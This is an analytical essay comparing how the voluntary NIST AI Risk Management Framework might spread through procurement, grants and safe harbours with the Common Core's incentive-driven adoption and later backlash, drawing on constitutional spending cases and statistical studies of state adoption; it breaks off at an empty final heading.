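# Voluntary AI standards spread by incentives, and the risk of a Common Core-style backlash

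## What is being compared: AI risk frameworks, incentives and the Common Core

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a set of practices for finding and reducing the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published it in January 2023. It is voluntary, so an organisation may follow all, part or none of it. Governments can encourage wider use without requiring it by refusing to buy from suppliers that ignore it, reserving grants for bodies that follow it, or protecting firms that follow it from some legal claims.

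The Common Core, a shared set of school standards in mathematics and English, came out in June 2010, and 45 states and the District of Columbia adopted it. No federal law required them to, but the federal government favoured states that did when it granted money and exemptions. A political revolt followed, and many states repealed or rewrote the standards. An AI framework that spreads quickly across the country through incentives may meet the same reaction.

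One large difference between the two cases is who adopts the standards. State governments adopted the Common Core, and its effects reached families through their children's schools. The adopters of the AI RMF are mostly firms and public agencies, and a job applicant rejected by an AI system is unlikely to know whether the employer followed it. Parents who disliked the Common Core could complain to a governor who had to face voters, whereas a firm that dislikes a condition in a government contract has lawyers and lobbyists and can also choose not to bid.

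### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act gave NIST's director two years from January 2021 to work with companies and other bodies on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". Congress therefore made the framework voluntary from the start, rather than NIST conceding this to industry later. The act also called for common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety and bias, and barred the framework from requiring any particular technology product.

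NIST drafted in the open. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The finished document describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system (safety, privacy and fairness are among them) and then sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

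- Govern concerns the organisation itself: its policies, its training, and who answers for which decision.
- Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt.
- Measure is the testing and tracking of the risks that mapping has turned up.
- Manage puts money and staff onto those risks, and includes plans for responding to failures and recovering from them.

Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories, which NIST wrote as outcomes to reach rather than steps to take. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST adds that the actions are not a checklist and that an organisation may select among the categories. One category under Govern prioritises workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST is now revising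 the framework to remove such references, under a White House instruction of July 2025. NIST is also adding to the framework. Its main page for the project, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a companion profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure from April 2026.

A profile adapts the four functions to one setting, and NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring as an example. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under Govern, the employer decides who is responsible for the software and writes a policy on its use. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, has published questions for this stage, including whether contracts require the vendor to disclose its bias tests. Under Map, the employer writes down what the ranking is for and where it could go wrong. For instance, a gap in a CV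 may reflect a disability. Under Measure, the employer tests the rankings before use and at intervals afterwards. One method is counterfactual testing, which Gray and Rice (2026), of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, recommend in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies*. Here it would mean changing one detail of a CV, such as the name, and checking whether the score changes. Under Manage, the employer acts on the results. In an example from Gray and Rice, a screening tool surfaces fewer candidates from one region after an update. Staff report the change to the company's AI governance committee, which can pause the tool, call in the developer and record its decision.

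Workday, a large seller of human resources software, adopted the framework without any reward from government. According to Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, an account on NIST's website, the company matched its existing controls to the framework's categories, set up an advisory board of senior executives and wrote a questionnaire for the AI tools it buys from others. Its stated reasons were largely commercial, namely to keep its customers' trust and show them how rigorous its governance was. The account is the company's own, and Workday had taken part in every stage of the framework's development, so it is hardly a typical adopter. Its case does fit the claim in Mueller and Yoo's *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) that voluntary standards in general are adopted mainly because of market forces. However, Mueller and Yoo favour governing AI through private standards and write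 chiefly about private standards bodies, whereas NIST is a government agency.

The AI RMF sets no limit on how skewed the CV rankings can be. NIST left risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation will bear to reach its goals, to each organisation and to any law or sector rule that already applies. It also acknowledged that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. Two employers could work through all four functions, find the same skew and make opposite decisions about it. This flexibility makes the framework easy to accept, but it also makes it hard for a legislature to reward compliance. Somebody would have to decide what counts as compliance, and NIST does not validate or endorse any organisation's use of the framework.

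ISO/IEC 42001 is the certifiable counterpart to NIST's AI RMF. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published this international standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs, checks and improves its management of AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it, under rules for certifying bodies that ISO (2025) issued in July 2025. Private assessors have begun to do something similar for the AI RMF. In June 2025, Workday (2025) announced both an ISO certificate and a separate outside attestation that its programme matched NIST's framework.

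### The Common Core

The National Governors Association (NGA) and the Council of Chief State School Officers (CCSSO), whose members head state education departments, began writing the Common Core in 2009. *Introduction to the Common Core State Standards* (CCSSO and NGA Center, 2010) presents the final text as work done on behalf of 48 states, two territories and the District of Columbia, and describes it as the knowledge and skills that pupils need by the end of high school to succeed in college and careers. Gewertz (2010) reported in *Education Week* that the project was a response to an uneven patchwork of standards, in which expectations differed between states and even between schools, and many pupils left unprepared. The Common Core set expectations from kindergarten to the end of high school and let states and districts decide how to teach to them.

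Gewertz described months of closed-door drafting of the Common Core, then months of revision with feedback from state officials, teachers' unions and other groups. eSchool News' *Final common standards in English, math released* (2010) reported roughly 10,000 public comments on the draft. The two associations chose their label carefully when they launched the standards at a Georgia high school. NGA Center and CCSSO's *National Governors Association And State Education Chiefs Launch Common State Academic Standards* (2010) called the standards "state-led", which was accurate about the drafting and politically useful in a country where states have traditionally been responsible for schooling.

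States adopted the Common Core quickly. Center for the Study of Federalism's *Common Core State Standards (inc. Race to the Top) (2009)*, a reference article, counts 43 states and the District of Columbia by 2010 and three more states in 2011. NASBE, the National Association of State Boards of Education, gives the more usual total of 45 states and the District. The country was in a severe recession, and the federal government was running Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion grant competition that rewarded states for adopting common standards, among other policies. From 2011 the federal education department also offered states with similar standards relief from the No Child Left Behind Act, then the main federal schools law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups backed the Common Core. Its opponents included advocates of states' rights, who objected to federal overreach and the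 loss of local control, as well as some teachers, opponents of standardised testing and critics of the content. In 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that affirmed each state's right to withdraw from the Common Core and barred the federal government from making participation a condition of funds or waivers. Many states went on to repeal or revise the standards, although by 2017 analysts had found few major changes in the revised versions.

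Opponents attacked the Common Core as federal overreach even though federal officials did not write it. A federal agency did write the AI RMF, backed by an act of Congress, so the AI RMF would be more exposed to a revolt if federal authorship were the cause. The Center for the Study of Federalism mainly attributes the backlash to the federal government's support for standards that others had written. That is plausible, but a short history cannot separate anger about the grants and waivers from anger about the tests and the content, because they all arrived in the same few years.

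### Ways to spread a voluntary standard

A government can spread a standard in several ways, including grants and waivers. The table ranks six of these ways from weakest to strongest.

| Mechanism | Who chooses | What refusal costs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement: officials recommend the standard | The organisation | Nothing directly | The adopter |
| Safe harbour: following the standard protects a firm from some liability | The firm | A legal defence, if a case ever comes | The adopter, and people whose claims against it fail |
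| Procurement condition: suppliers must follow the standard | The supplier | The government's business | The supplier first, then taxpayers through higher prices |
| Conditional grant: money goes to bodies that adopt | The state or organisation that applies | The grant | Taxpayers everywhere, including in places that refuse |
| Waiver: adopters escape an existing duty | The body under that duty | Continued exposure to the old duty and its penalties | The adopter, and anyone whom the old duty protected |
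| Mandate: the law requires the standard | The government | Penalties | The adopter and its customers |

Even endorsement can cause friction. In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Labor promoted a guide to using AI in hiring without shutting out disabled applicants. A group the department funds had based the guide on the AI RMF. No employer had to use it, but *DOL Issues “AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework” Through Non-Governmental Organization*, written by Kelley, Wang and O’Brien for the employment law firm Littler, objected that employers were the guide's main audience and had no opportunity to comment directly on the draft.

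A standard that officials only recommend can also gain force in court. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc notes that American judges often look to industry standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. Fryc also writes that courts already use frameworks like the AI RMF this way. However, the negligence rulings quoted in support involve a school district and a cruise line, so the claim is better supported as a prediction about AI cases than as a description of existing ones.

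A safe harbour, such as the defence that Texas gives to firms that follow the AI RMF or a similar framework, makes the legal benefit explicit. A firm that declines it loses nothing until somebody brings a case, and the government spends almost nothing to offer it. If the defence succeeds, the loss falls on whoever would otherwise have won the case. These people are scattered and mostly do not know in advance who they are, so they are unlikely to organise against the safe harbour. A procurement condition, by contrast, burdens firms immediately, but only those that want to sell to the government.

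Grants and waivers differ in what happens to a state that refuses them. A state that passed up Race to the Top money might have had less to spend than its neighbours, but it faced no new threat. A state that passed up a waiver stayed under No Child Left Behind, which required every pupil to be proficient in English and mathematics by 2014, a target no state could realistically meet. States were still formally free to refuse a waiver, but it was close to a mandate because the government offering relief had also imposed the requirement.

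A mandate, at the top of the scale, need not apply to private firms. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would bind federal agencies and affect companies mainly as suppliers to them.

The ranking is rough, because the size of an incentive matters as much as its kind. A contractor with one large government customer has less freedom under a procurement condition than a small firm has under a mandate that nobody enforces. Some laws also fit none of the rows well. As Fryc describes, California makes developers of frontier AI models disclose whether and how far they follow recognised standards. It still lets them choose their practices.

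### Backlash, durability and the three comparisons

In this comparison, backlash means organised opposition that arises after a policy is adopted and tries to reverse it. Public evidence of backlash includes repeal bills, executive orders that withdraw a state from a programme, lawsuits, campaigns by named groups, and candidates who run on repeal. Objections to a draft do not count. For example, persuading a legislature to remove a reference to the AI RMF from an existing law would be backlash, but getting it removed from a pending bill would be ordinary lawmaking. Firms have strong reasons to fight a condition before it passes, and counting that as backlash would make the AI case look more like Common Core than it is. Falling support in polls may be an early sign of backlash, but it does not count unless opponents organise.

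Durability is how much of a standard's text, use and legal backing remains after opposition or a change of government. Text is the easiest to check, by comparing the old and new versions. Legal backing can be checked in the statutes, grant rules and contracts that still refer to the standard. Use, meaning what schools actually teach or how firms manage risk, is much harder to observe. It is especially hard for the AI RMF because NIST does not certify anyone and much of the evidence is companies' statements about themselves. A standard can also lose some of these and keep others. The Common Core lost its federal incentives in 2015 but kept most of its content, so a single verdict of "survived" or "failed" would be misleading.

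Comparing adoption of the Common Core and the AI RMF requires knowing whether incentives caused it. The governor and schools chief of every state except Alaska and Texas had agreed to take part in the Common Core in 2009, before any Race to the Top award, and Workday adopted the AI RMF with no public reward. Rapid adoption after an incentive is therefore weak evidence that the incentive caused it. A useful test would compare adopters who faced different incentives, or who faced the same one at different times.

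For a backlash against AI standards to resemble the one against the Common Core, the opposition has to come from similar sources as well as be similar in volume. Business groups supported the Common Core, and businesses are the main parties that AI conditions would bind, so the same coalition could not simply form again around AI. Not every revolt against an AI framework would repeat the earlier one, because a company that resents the cost of an audit has a different grievance from a voter who thinks Washington has taken over the local school, even if both want the same clause repealed.

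Judging durability requires evidence of what opponents removed when they won. A repeal that removes a name and a funding condition but leaves the practices in use is a much smaller loss than one that ends the practices. The Common Core's record up to 2017 looks more like the first kind of repeal.

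## Theory and constitutional law: when an incentive counts as pressure

Critics of the Common Core said that Washington had forced it on the states, and its defenders replied that the states had adopted it voluntarily. American constitutional law has tests for distinguishing coercion from voluntary agreement, because the federal government often pays states to do things it could not order them to do. These tests determine whether an incentive is lawful, but a lawful grant can still provoke a backlash.

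### The limits on conditional grants

The Constitution allows Congress to spend for the "general Welfare", and Congress may attach conditions to the money. The main tests come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). In 1984 Congress had told the transport secretary to withhold some highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued and lost. The Court put five questions to the condition:

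- Does the spending serve the general welfare? Courts mostly leave this to Congress.
- Is the condition unambiguous, so that a state knows what it is accepting?
- Does the condition relate to the federal interest in the programme? The Court held that a uniform drinking age served safe interstate travel, one of the main purposes of highway money.
- Would it lead the state to do something that is itself unconstitutional? Raising a drinking age violates nobody's rights.
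- Is the inducement so strong that "pressure turns into compulsion"? South Dakota stood to lose only 5% of certain highway grants.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still lists clear notice, relatedness and the ban on coercion among the limits on grant conditions. Relatedness rarely blocks a condition. In her dissent, which appears in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that Congress could insist on safe highways in return for highway money, but she thought a drinking age was too remote from building them. Her view lost. According to a commentary from the National Constitution Center, a grant's purpose can usually be framed broadly enough for a condition to pass. A requirement to follow the AI RMF would pass easily if it came with money for buying AI systems, but attaching it to highway money would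 be much closer to what O'Connor objected to.

The Supreme Court first found a funding condition coercive in 2012. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 told states to open Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. Chief Justice John Roberts called this threat "a gun to the head" in his opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*. The Court left the expansion in place and let Congress attach the new terms to the new money, but barred it from taking existing funds away from states that refused.

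The size of the sum and whether states already depend on it therefore both matter. A briefing by the Wisconsin Legislature (2021) highlights the Court's remark that "theoretical voluntariness is not enough". However, the Court did not say how much is too much, so any sum between those in *Dole* and *NFIB* is open to argument.

Race to the Top offered new money, so it is lawful under *NFIB*. The No Child Left Behind waivers are harder to classify. States without a waiver were still bound by a target they could not meet, and many of their school districts had to set aside part of their federal money for tutoring and school transfers. A critic could call that a threat to existing funds. The government could answer that the burden came from a valid 2001 law, and that offering relief from a burden is different from imposing one.

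### Commandeering and the question of blame

Congress cannot simply give states orders instead of offering them grants. Lawyers call such orders commandeering, and the leading case is *New York v. United States* (1992), which Oregon State University's *Constraints on Congressional Power* reprints in part. Congress wanted states to arrange for the disposal of their radioactive waste, and it used three kinds of pressure. States that met deadlines received payments, while those that missed them faced rising charges, and eventually exclusion, at other states' disposal sites. Any state that still had no arrangements by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste and pay for any damage caused by its failure to take possession promptly. The Supreme Court upheld the payments and the charges. It struck down the forced ownership because a state could avoid it only by regulating as Congress instructed,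 and Congress had no power to impose either requirement. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court extended the rule to local police chiefs, whom Congress had ordered to run background checks on handgun buyers.

The Court justified the rule partly on grounds of political accountability. If Congress offers money, a state's residents keep the final decision and can punish the officials who made it, but if Congress gives orders, state officials may "bear the brunt of public disapproval" while the federal officials who wrote the policy escape it. *Printz* added that members of Congress could take credit for solving a problem without raising taxes to pay for it. The Court repeated the accountability argument in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting.

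This argument assumes that voters can distinguish a federal incentive from a requirement, but the Common Core suggests that they often cannot. States adopted the standards under federal grants and waivers, so by the Court's reasoning voters should have held their own governors and school boards responsible. Many blamed the federal government instead, and governors who had signed up could do the same. The Court had worried about federal officials shifting blame to state officials, but an incentive also makes the reverse possible.

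Conditions on AI suppliers are less likely to confuse the people they bind, because a contractor knows which agency wrote the clause. The contractor also could not bring a commandeering claim, because the rule against commandeering protects states, and Congress may regulate private firms directly.

### Louisiana's lawsuit

Bobby Jindal, the Republican governor of Louisiana, took the coercion argument to court in August 2014. He alleged in his complaint that federal grant rules were forcing states towards a national curriculum, according to the opinion piece *Jindal Challenges Obama’s “Unlawful Coercion” into Common Core* (Burke and Kloster, 2014). The federal education department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Jindal had no standing to sue. Judge Shelly Dick let the case continue, but she remarked that Jindal had signed Louisiana's applications for the grant money "with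 great fanfare" (Education Week, 2015).

In September 2015, Judge Dick refused to block the federal policy. Ujifusa (2015), in *Federal Judge Rejects La. Gov. Bobby Jindal's Bid to Block Common Core*, quotes her finding of "simply no evidence" that anyone had forced Louisiana to apply for a grant or adopt particular standards. She also found that other states had obtained waivers without the Common Core, and that states which dropped it had not suffered the losses Jindal feared. The closest to a counterexample is Oklahoma, which lost its waiver after dropping the standards but regained it once the state's colleges had approved its previous standards as the replacement. A Hoover Institution commentary argues that the case depended on the word "curriculum". Federal law bars the government from interfering with curriculum, and Dick held that the Common Core was not a curriculum.

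The suit never went to trial. *Judge Issues Final Ruling Against Jindal's Common Core Suit* (Deslatte) reports that Jindal's own lawyer asked Dick to make her ruling final so that Jindal could appeal sooner. Jindal appealed to the Fifth Circuit (Associated Press, *Jindal Appeals Ruling Against His Common Core Suit*), but his Democratic successor dropped the appeal in February 2016. *Louisiana Drops Common-Core Lawsuit* (Burnette, 2016) explains that the new governor thought the suit unnecessary because Congress had barred federal officials from mandating standards and Louisiana was rewriting its own.

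The only ruling on the merits came from one trial judge after a two-day hearing, in a case brought by a governor who had eagerly sought the money. The ruling is good evidence that Louisiana chose the Common Core. A reluctant state with a larger award might have had a better case, but it would still have had to explain how other states were able to refuse.

A challenger today might argue that the education department set the conditions without authority from Congress. Congress gave Race to the Top a few broad priorities, and according to Howell (2015), in *Results of President Obama’s Race to the Top*, the department decided which policies to reward and by how much. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), a law review article, says that spending disputes of this kind were once rare and have become routine under President Trump. The Congressional Research Service's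 *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) treats the power to set conditions as part of Congress's power to spend, and judges have begun to rule against agencies that set conditions Congress did not authorise. Klasfeld (2026), in *Trump can’t hold terror funds ‘hostage’ to coerce election reforms*, describes a September ruling against an agency that tied 20% of some counterterrorism grants to changes in how elections are run, a use of the money that Congress had not authorised. Law360's *9th Circ. Panel Largely Upholds Block On Feds' Grant Terms* reports a similar decision on housing and transport grants. A state whose AI laws put its federal grants at risk could raise the same objection.

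### How large the sums were

| Case | Money at stake | Relative size | New or existing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dole* | 5% of certain highway grants | Under 0.5% of South Dakota's whole budget | Existing |
| *NFIB* | All federal Medicaid funding | Over 10% of a typical state's whole budget | Existing |
| Race to the Top, Tennessee | About $500 million | 10% of one year's state school budget | New |
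| Race to the Top, Delaware | About $120 million | 5.7% of one year's state school budget | New |

Tennessee's 10% is a share of the state's school budget, while the similar Medicaid figure is a share of a state's whole budget. If schools account for a fifth of state spending, which is a rough but reasonable estimate, Tennessee's award was about 2% of one year's whole budget. Spread over the grant's four years, that is about 0.5% a year, roughly the share that the Court called mild in *Dole*.

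States also could not count on winning. Forty of them and the District of Columbia entered the first round, and only Tennessee and Delaware won. Standards and assessments carried 70 of the 500 available points. Four states never applied, including Alaska, whose education commissioner cited concerns about federal power. Louisiana won $17 million in the third round, a tiny part of what it spends on schools. Its governor still sued, so in that case at least, the size of the grant does not explain the strength of the complaint.

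This arithmetic probably understates the incentive. The competition followed a severe recession, when states were short of cash. States also changed their laws merely to improve their chances of winning. Illinois overhauled how it evaluated teachers before submitting its first application, and it did not win until the third round.

A firm can lose federal sales much as a state can lose a grant. Two hypothetical software companies each have sales of $100 million a year and a 10% profit margin. Federal agencies begin to require suppliers to follow the AI RMF, which would cost either company $500,000 a year in staff time and paperwork. One sells the government $2 million a year and makes $200,000 on it, so it would do better to stop bidding. The other sells it $40 million and makes $4 million, so it will comply rather than lose 40% of its sales. That is about four times the share of income that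 the Court thought a state had no real choice but to protect. Yet the company could not use the *NFIB* argument, which rests on the states being "separate and independent sovereigns".

A company is only loosely comparable to a state, because it can look for other customers or put the cost into its next bid, while a state has only one federal government to deal with. The scope of the condition also matters. A rule that covers only the product an agency buys resembles O'Connor's example of requiring safe highways. If the supplier had to apply the framework to everything it makes, including products for private customers, the cost could be many times higher and the objection much stronger.

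### Why incentives might provoke a backlash

In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic account of how a small dispute becomes a large one. He compared politics to a street fight with a crowd watching. The losing side tries to draw the crowd in because new participants can change the result, and the winning side wants the crowd to stay out for the same reason. Incentives tend to produce private disputes. Officials settle the terms with governors or suppliers, few other people notice, and anyone who loses has a reason to draw more people in. Opponents of the Common Core drew in parents. Ashley Jochim and Lesley Lavery have applied Schattschneider's idea to the Common Core statistically.

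Schattschneider's account fits AI less well. Companies are the most obvious losers from an AI condition, and those with good lobbyists usually prefer to fight in private. Rejected job applicants might gain from a public fight, but they would want stricter rules.

Aaron Wildavsky's phrase "policy as its own cause", from *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979), describes how government programmes create problems that later programmes have to solve. The history of the Common Core follows this pattern. The impossible target in No Child Left Behind led to the waivers, and the conditions on the waivers contributed to the revolt that led Congress to forbid such conditions. An AI safe harbour could start a similar chain, because any legal definition of following the AI RMF would give people something new to dispute. Wildavsky's idea explains why objections keep coming, but it does little to predict who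 will organise them.

In *Countermobilization* (2023), Eric Patashnik argues that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses, overreach or disturb arrangements that people are attached to, and that party polarisation makes this more likely. Race to the Top disturbed such arrangements. Its largest category, at 138 points, covered teachers and school leaders, and it encouraged judging teachers partly by their pupils' test scores. Marsh and Wohlstetter, in *Recent Trends in Intergovernmental Relations* (2013), cite research describing the grants as "political cover" for reforms that interest groups had previously blocked. That cover helped governors at the time but left those groups with a grievance, and the Common Core was the best-known part of the package.

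A bundle of reforms can therefore turn people against a standard they would have accepted on its own. *The Capitol in the Classroom* (Constantine, 2016), an undergraduate thesis, blames the standards' troubles in New York on a rushed rollout, heavy testing and weak support from teachers and parents. If that is right, the incentive caused harm mainly by setting the timetable and adding the tests. This is one student's interpretation of events in one state, but it offers an alternative to the idea that people simply disliked federal money.

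A backlash also doesn't require a change in public opinion. In *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), Benjamin Bishin and colleagues tested the common belief that advances in gay rights turn the public against gay people. They found no shift in opinion and traced the opposition to organised leaders. The result may not carry over fully to technical standards. Most people already had views on gay rights, whereas few had any on school standards in 2010, and people who have not yet made up their minds are easier to lead. Even so, the finding suggests that polls may not reveal a coming backlash, because a few well-placed groups could get an AI framework removed from a statute while most voters remained indifferent to it.

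### Why choice might prevent one

The opposite argument is that when nobody has to follow a standard, the organisations that do are mostly those that find it cheap or useful, and those with the strongest objections stay out. Adopters who helped to draft the text also had a chance to remove terms they found unacceptable, so they will find it awkward to say later that somebody forced them. Workday's adoption of the AI RMF fits this description.

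Education policy also provides some support. Marsh and Wohlstetter report that the Anchorage school board adopted the Common Core after Alaska had declined to, because the board wanted to compare its schools with those of similar cities. They argue more generally that federal programmes often strengthen local bodies, which adapt a policy to their own needs as they carry it out. They also note that in the 1990s some 40 states used the mathematics standards of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, a professional association, as a model. No incentive programme on the scale of Race to the Top backed those standards.

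However, the mathematics standards were also at the centre of the "math wars" of the 1990s, in which parents and mathematicians, most prominently in California, campaigned against the teaching methods associated with them. Voluntary adoption did not prevent this conflict, because consent from state officials did not amount to consent from the parents who lived with the results. The Common Core had the same weakness, since governors and state school chiefs took part from the start and most parents did not. Jindal's lawsuit shows that even adopters can withdraw their consent when the politics change.

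The argument from choice is stronger for AI firms than for public agencies. A firm that adopts the framework usually pays for it and does the work itself, while a public agency's AI systems make decisions about people who had no say in whether the agency adopted it.

### Where the two views disagree

On the pressure view, incentives push standards through faster than consent can form, and opposition follows. On the choice view, adopters who were free to refuse have little reason to revolt. The two make different predictions on five points:

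- Visibility to households: on the pressure view, trouble starts when families notice a change, such as unfamiliar homework or a new test, whatever officials agreed to beforehand. If choice is what counts, visible standards that officials freely adopted should face no more opposition than obscure ones.
- Speed of adoption: the fastest adopters should be the most loyal if they were simply the most willing. If they were rushing to meet a grant deadline, they should see more attempts at repeal.
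- Bundling with other reforms: the pressure view expects a standard to inherit the enemies of everything that arrives with it. The choice view expects opponents to go after the part they dislike, such as teacher evaluation, and leave the standard alone.
- Adoption by insulated bodies: an appointed board can consult experts and settle the details calmly, which should make its decisions last. It can also leave the losers feeling shut out, in which case legislatures should later try to overturn what boards decided.
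- Identification with one party: once voters associate a standard with one party, the pressure view expects opposition to follow party lines, even in places that received no money. On the choice view, opposition should depend on what a standard costs and whether its adopters had a say, and should cross party lines.

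## Statistical studies of how states adopted and then fought the Common Core

Race to the Top made every state the same offer, and each state then decided whether to adopt the Common Core and, later, whether to fight it. Several researchers have used these decisions to study why some states adopted the standards sooner than others and why legislators turned against them. Their results can test parts of the pressure view and the choice view, but the effect of the incentive is hard to isolate because all the states received the offer at once.

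### What Race to the Top rewarded

The competition scored states out of 500 points. A state could earn up to 40 points, or 8% of the total, by developing and adopting common standards. It could earn another 10 by developing common tests and 20 by helping schools with the change, which brought the standards and assessments category to 70. The Center for the Study of Federalism credits adoption with up to 70 points, which is the total for the whole category. Favourable conditions for charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, were also worth up to 40 points, and evaluating and improving teachers and principals on the basis of performance was worth up to 58.

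Jochim and Lavery (2015) write in *The Evolving Politics of the Common Core* that the competition "all but required" states to adopt the standards. The points alone do not support that claim, but the timetable added to the pressure. Second-round applications were due on 1 June 2010, within days of the standards' release. The U.S. Department of Education's *RTT Notice Inviting Applications* allowed a state to amend its application until 2 August, but only to show that it had adopted common standards since 1 June. States that wanted the points therefore had about two months, over the summer, to consider the final text.

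The rules called for standards that were "substantially identical" across a group of states, to which each state could add up to 15% of its own material. They did not name the Common Core, but adopting it was the obvious way to comply. The governor, the state schools chief and the president of the state board of education had to sign the application, but the legislature had no formal role in it.

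The department also refused to consider applications that dealt only with standards. Each application had to cover four areas: standards and tests, data systems, the quality of teachers and principals, and the worst-performing schools. A state was ineligible if its laws stopped officials from linking pupils' test results to individual teachers for evaluation. *The Politics of the Common Core Assessments*, from the Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), describes a further $350 million federal competition to develop tests matched to the standards. Two groups of states won the money, and 44 states initially signed up to use one group's tests or the other's.

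The No Child Left Behind waivers, which began in 2011, required states to have standards that prepared pupils for college and careers. A state could use standards shared by a significant number of states or have its own approved by a network of its colleges and universities. Jochim and Lavery report that many states chose the first option because the Common Core was the easiest way to qualify. However, about 43 states had already adopted the Common Core by the end of 2010, so the waivers can explain very few adoptions. They mainly gave states a reason to keep the standards, and they tied the standards more closely to teacher evaluation, another condition of a waiver.

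### How quickly states adopted

The standards were released in June 2010. On 9 July, Education Week counted 23 states that had adopted them, in most cases with little opposition. The count reached 27 by 21 July (eSchool News, *Many states embracing common core standards*, 2010), 34 by 6 August (Sawchuk, *More Than Two-Thirds of States Adopt Core Standards*, 2010) and 36 by 25 August (eSchool News, *Did Race to the Top help or hurt the push*, 2010). Jochim and Lavery incorrectly date the release to August 2010 and write that 39 states had adopted the standards less than two months later. Two months after the actual release, the count was 34.

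Event history analysis is a method for studying a sequence like this one. For each period, the researcher takes the states that have not yet adopted and works out what share of them now do so, which is known as the hazard rate. The researcher then looks for features of the states, or of the periods, that go with a higher rate. The press counts are enough for the first step:

| Period in 2010 | States yet to adopt at the start | States that then adopted | Hazard rate |
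|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 21 July | 27 | 4 | 15% |
| 21 July to 6 August | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| 6 to 25 August | 16 | 2 | 13% |

The rate doubled in the period that included the deadline and then fell by more than half, even though the last period was the longest. This is good evidence that the deadline affected when states adopted. It is weaker evidence that the deadline affected whether they adopted at all, because in early July the Council of Chief State School Officers already expected 41 states to adopt by the end of the year. Massachusetts, which already had some of the most admired standards in the country, adopted on 19 July and won $250 million the following month. The money may well have decided the matter there, but a count of states cannot prove that it did.

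States that had no points at stake are more informative. Vermont and North Dakota never entered the competition, and both adopted the Common Core. Idaho, Kansas, Oregon, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wyoming lost in the first round and did not enter the second, so they had nothing to gain from meeting the August deadline, but all six adopted too. Virginia entered once and Nebraska twice, and neither adopted. The incentive was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption, although some of the eight states may have followed neighbours that were competing for the money. eSchool News also reported in August 2010 that the Obama administration's support might have turned some states away.

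### Howell's comparison of winners and losers

Howell tried to measure the competition's effect on state policy as a whole. For each state and the District of Columbia, a research team recorded which of about 20 policies that earned points in Race to the Top were in force in each year from 2001 to 2014. The team counted policies enacted by any statewide authority, whether a legislature, a governor or a board, but not proposals. It also tracked three similar policies that earned no points: tougher requirements for graduating from high school, tests that pupils must pass to move on from third grade, and tax credits for private-school scholarships.

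On average, states enacted about 10% of the favoured policies between 2001 and 2008, and 68% between 2009 and 2014. By 2014, states that had won money in any round had adopted 88%, states that had applied and lost had adopted 68%, and states that had never applied had adopted 56%. The three groups had been almost indistinguishable before the competition.

The figures do not isolate a causal effect. Every state could enter the competition, so there was no randomly excluded group to compare with, and the states that entered were probably keener on these reforms to begin with. The judges then chose winners partly for what they had already done and what they promised to do next. Winning therefore partly reflected a state's willingness to reform, and willing states would have enacted more of the policies anyway.

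The comparison group also has only four states, which never applied but still enacted more than half of the policies. If those four show what would have happened everywhere without the competition, then the competition raised the winners' total by 32 percentage points, and the rest of the surge was a national trend. Howell suspects that the competition influenced the four as well, in which case 32 points is too low. Alaska's governor, for example, defended a new rule tying teachers' evaluations to test results by pointing to nearly 20 states that already had one, all of them participants in Race to the Top. But if the winners were the states already most willing to enact the policies, 32 points is too high. Which error is larger can't be determined from Howell's data.

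The waivers also complicate the count, which runs to 2014, because from 2011 they rewarded many of the same policies, including in states that had won nothing. Howell reasonably argues that no other major initiative could explain the earlier surge, in 2009 and 2010.

Some of Howell's other results make it more likely that Race to the Top had a real effect. Winners were also more likely than non-applicants to enact the three unrewarded policies, but the link was less than half as strong as for the rewarded ones, so a general taste for reform does not explain the whole difference. In a spring 2014 survey of state legislators, about a third said the program had a "massive" or "big" impact on education policy in their state, and only 19% said it had none. Losing states were 31 points more likely to enact a policy they had promised in their applications than one they had not, even though they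 could no longer win a prize for it. Howell's interviews suggest that the work of applying built momentum for the policies, but states may also have promised what they already intended to do.

Only three of the roughly 20 policies concerned standards or tests. Most of the others dealt with teacher evaluation, charter schools, data and funding. Howell's numbers are so strong evidence that states enacted the whole package unusually fast, but only indirect evidence about why they adopted the Common Core.

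### Earlier reforms, policy networks and the Gates Foundation

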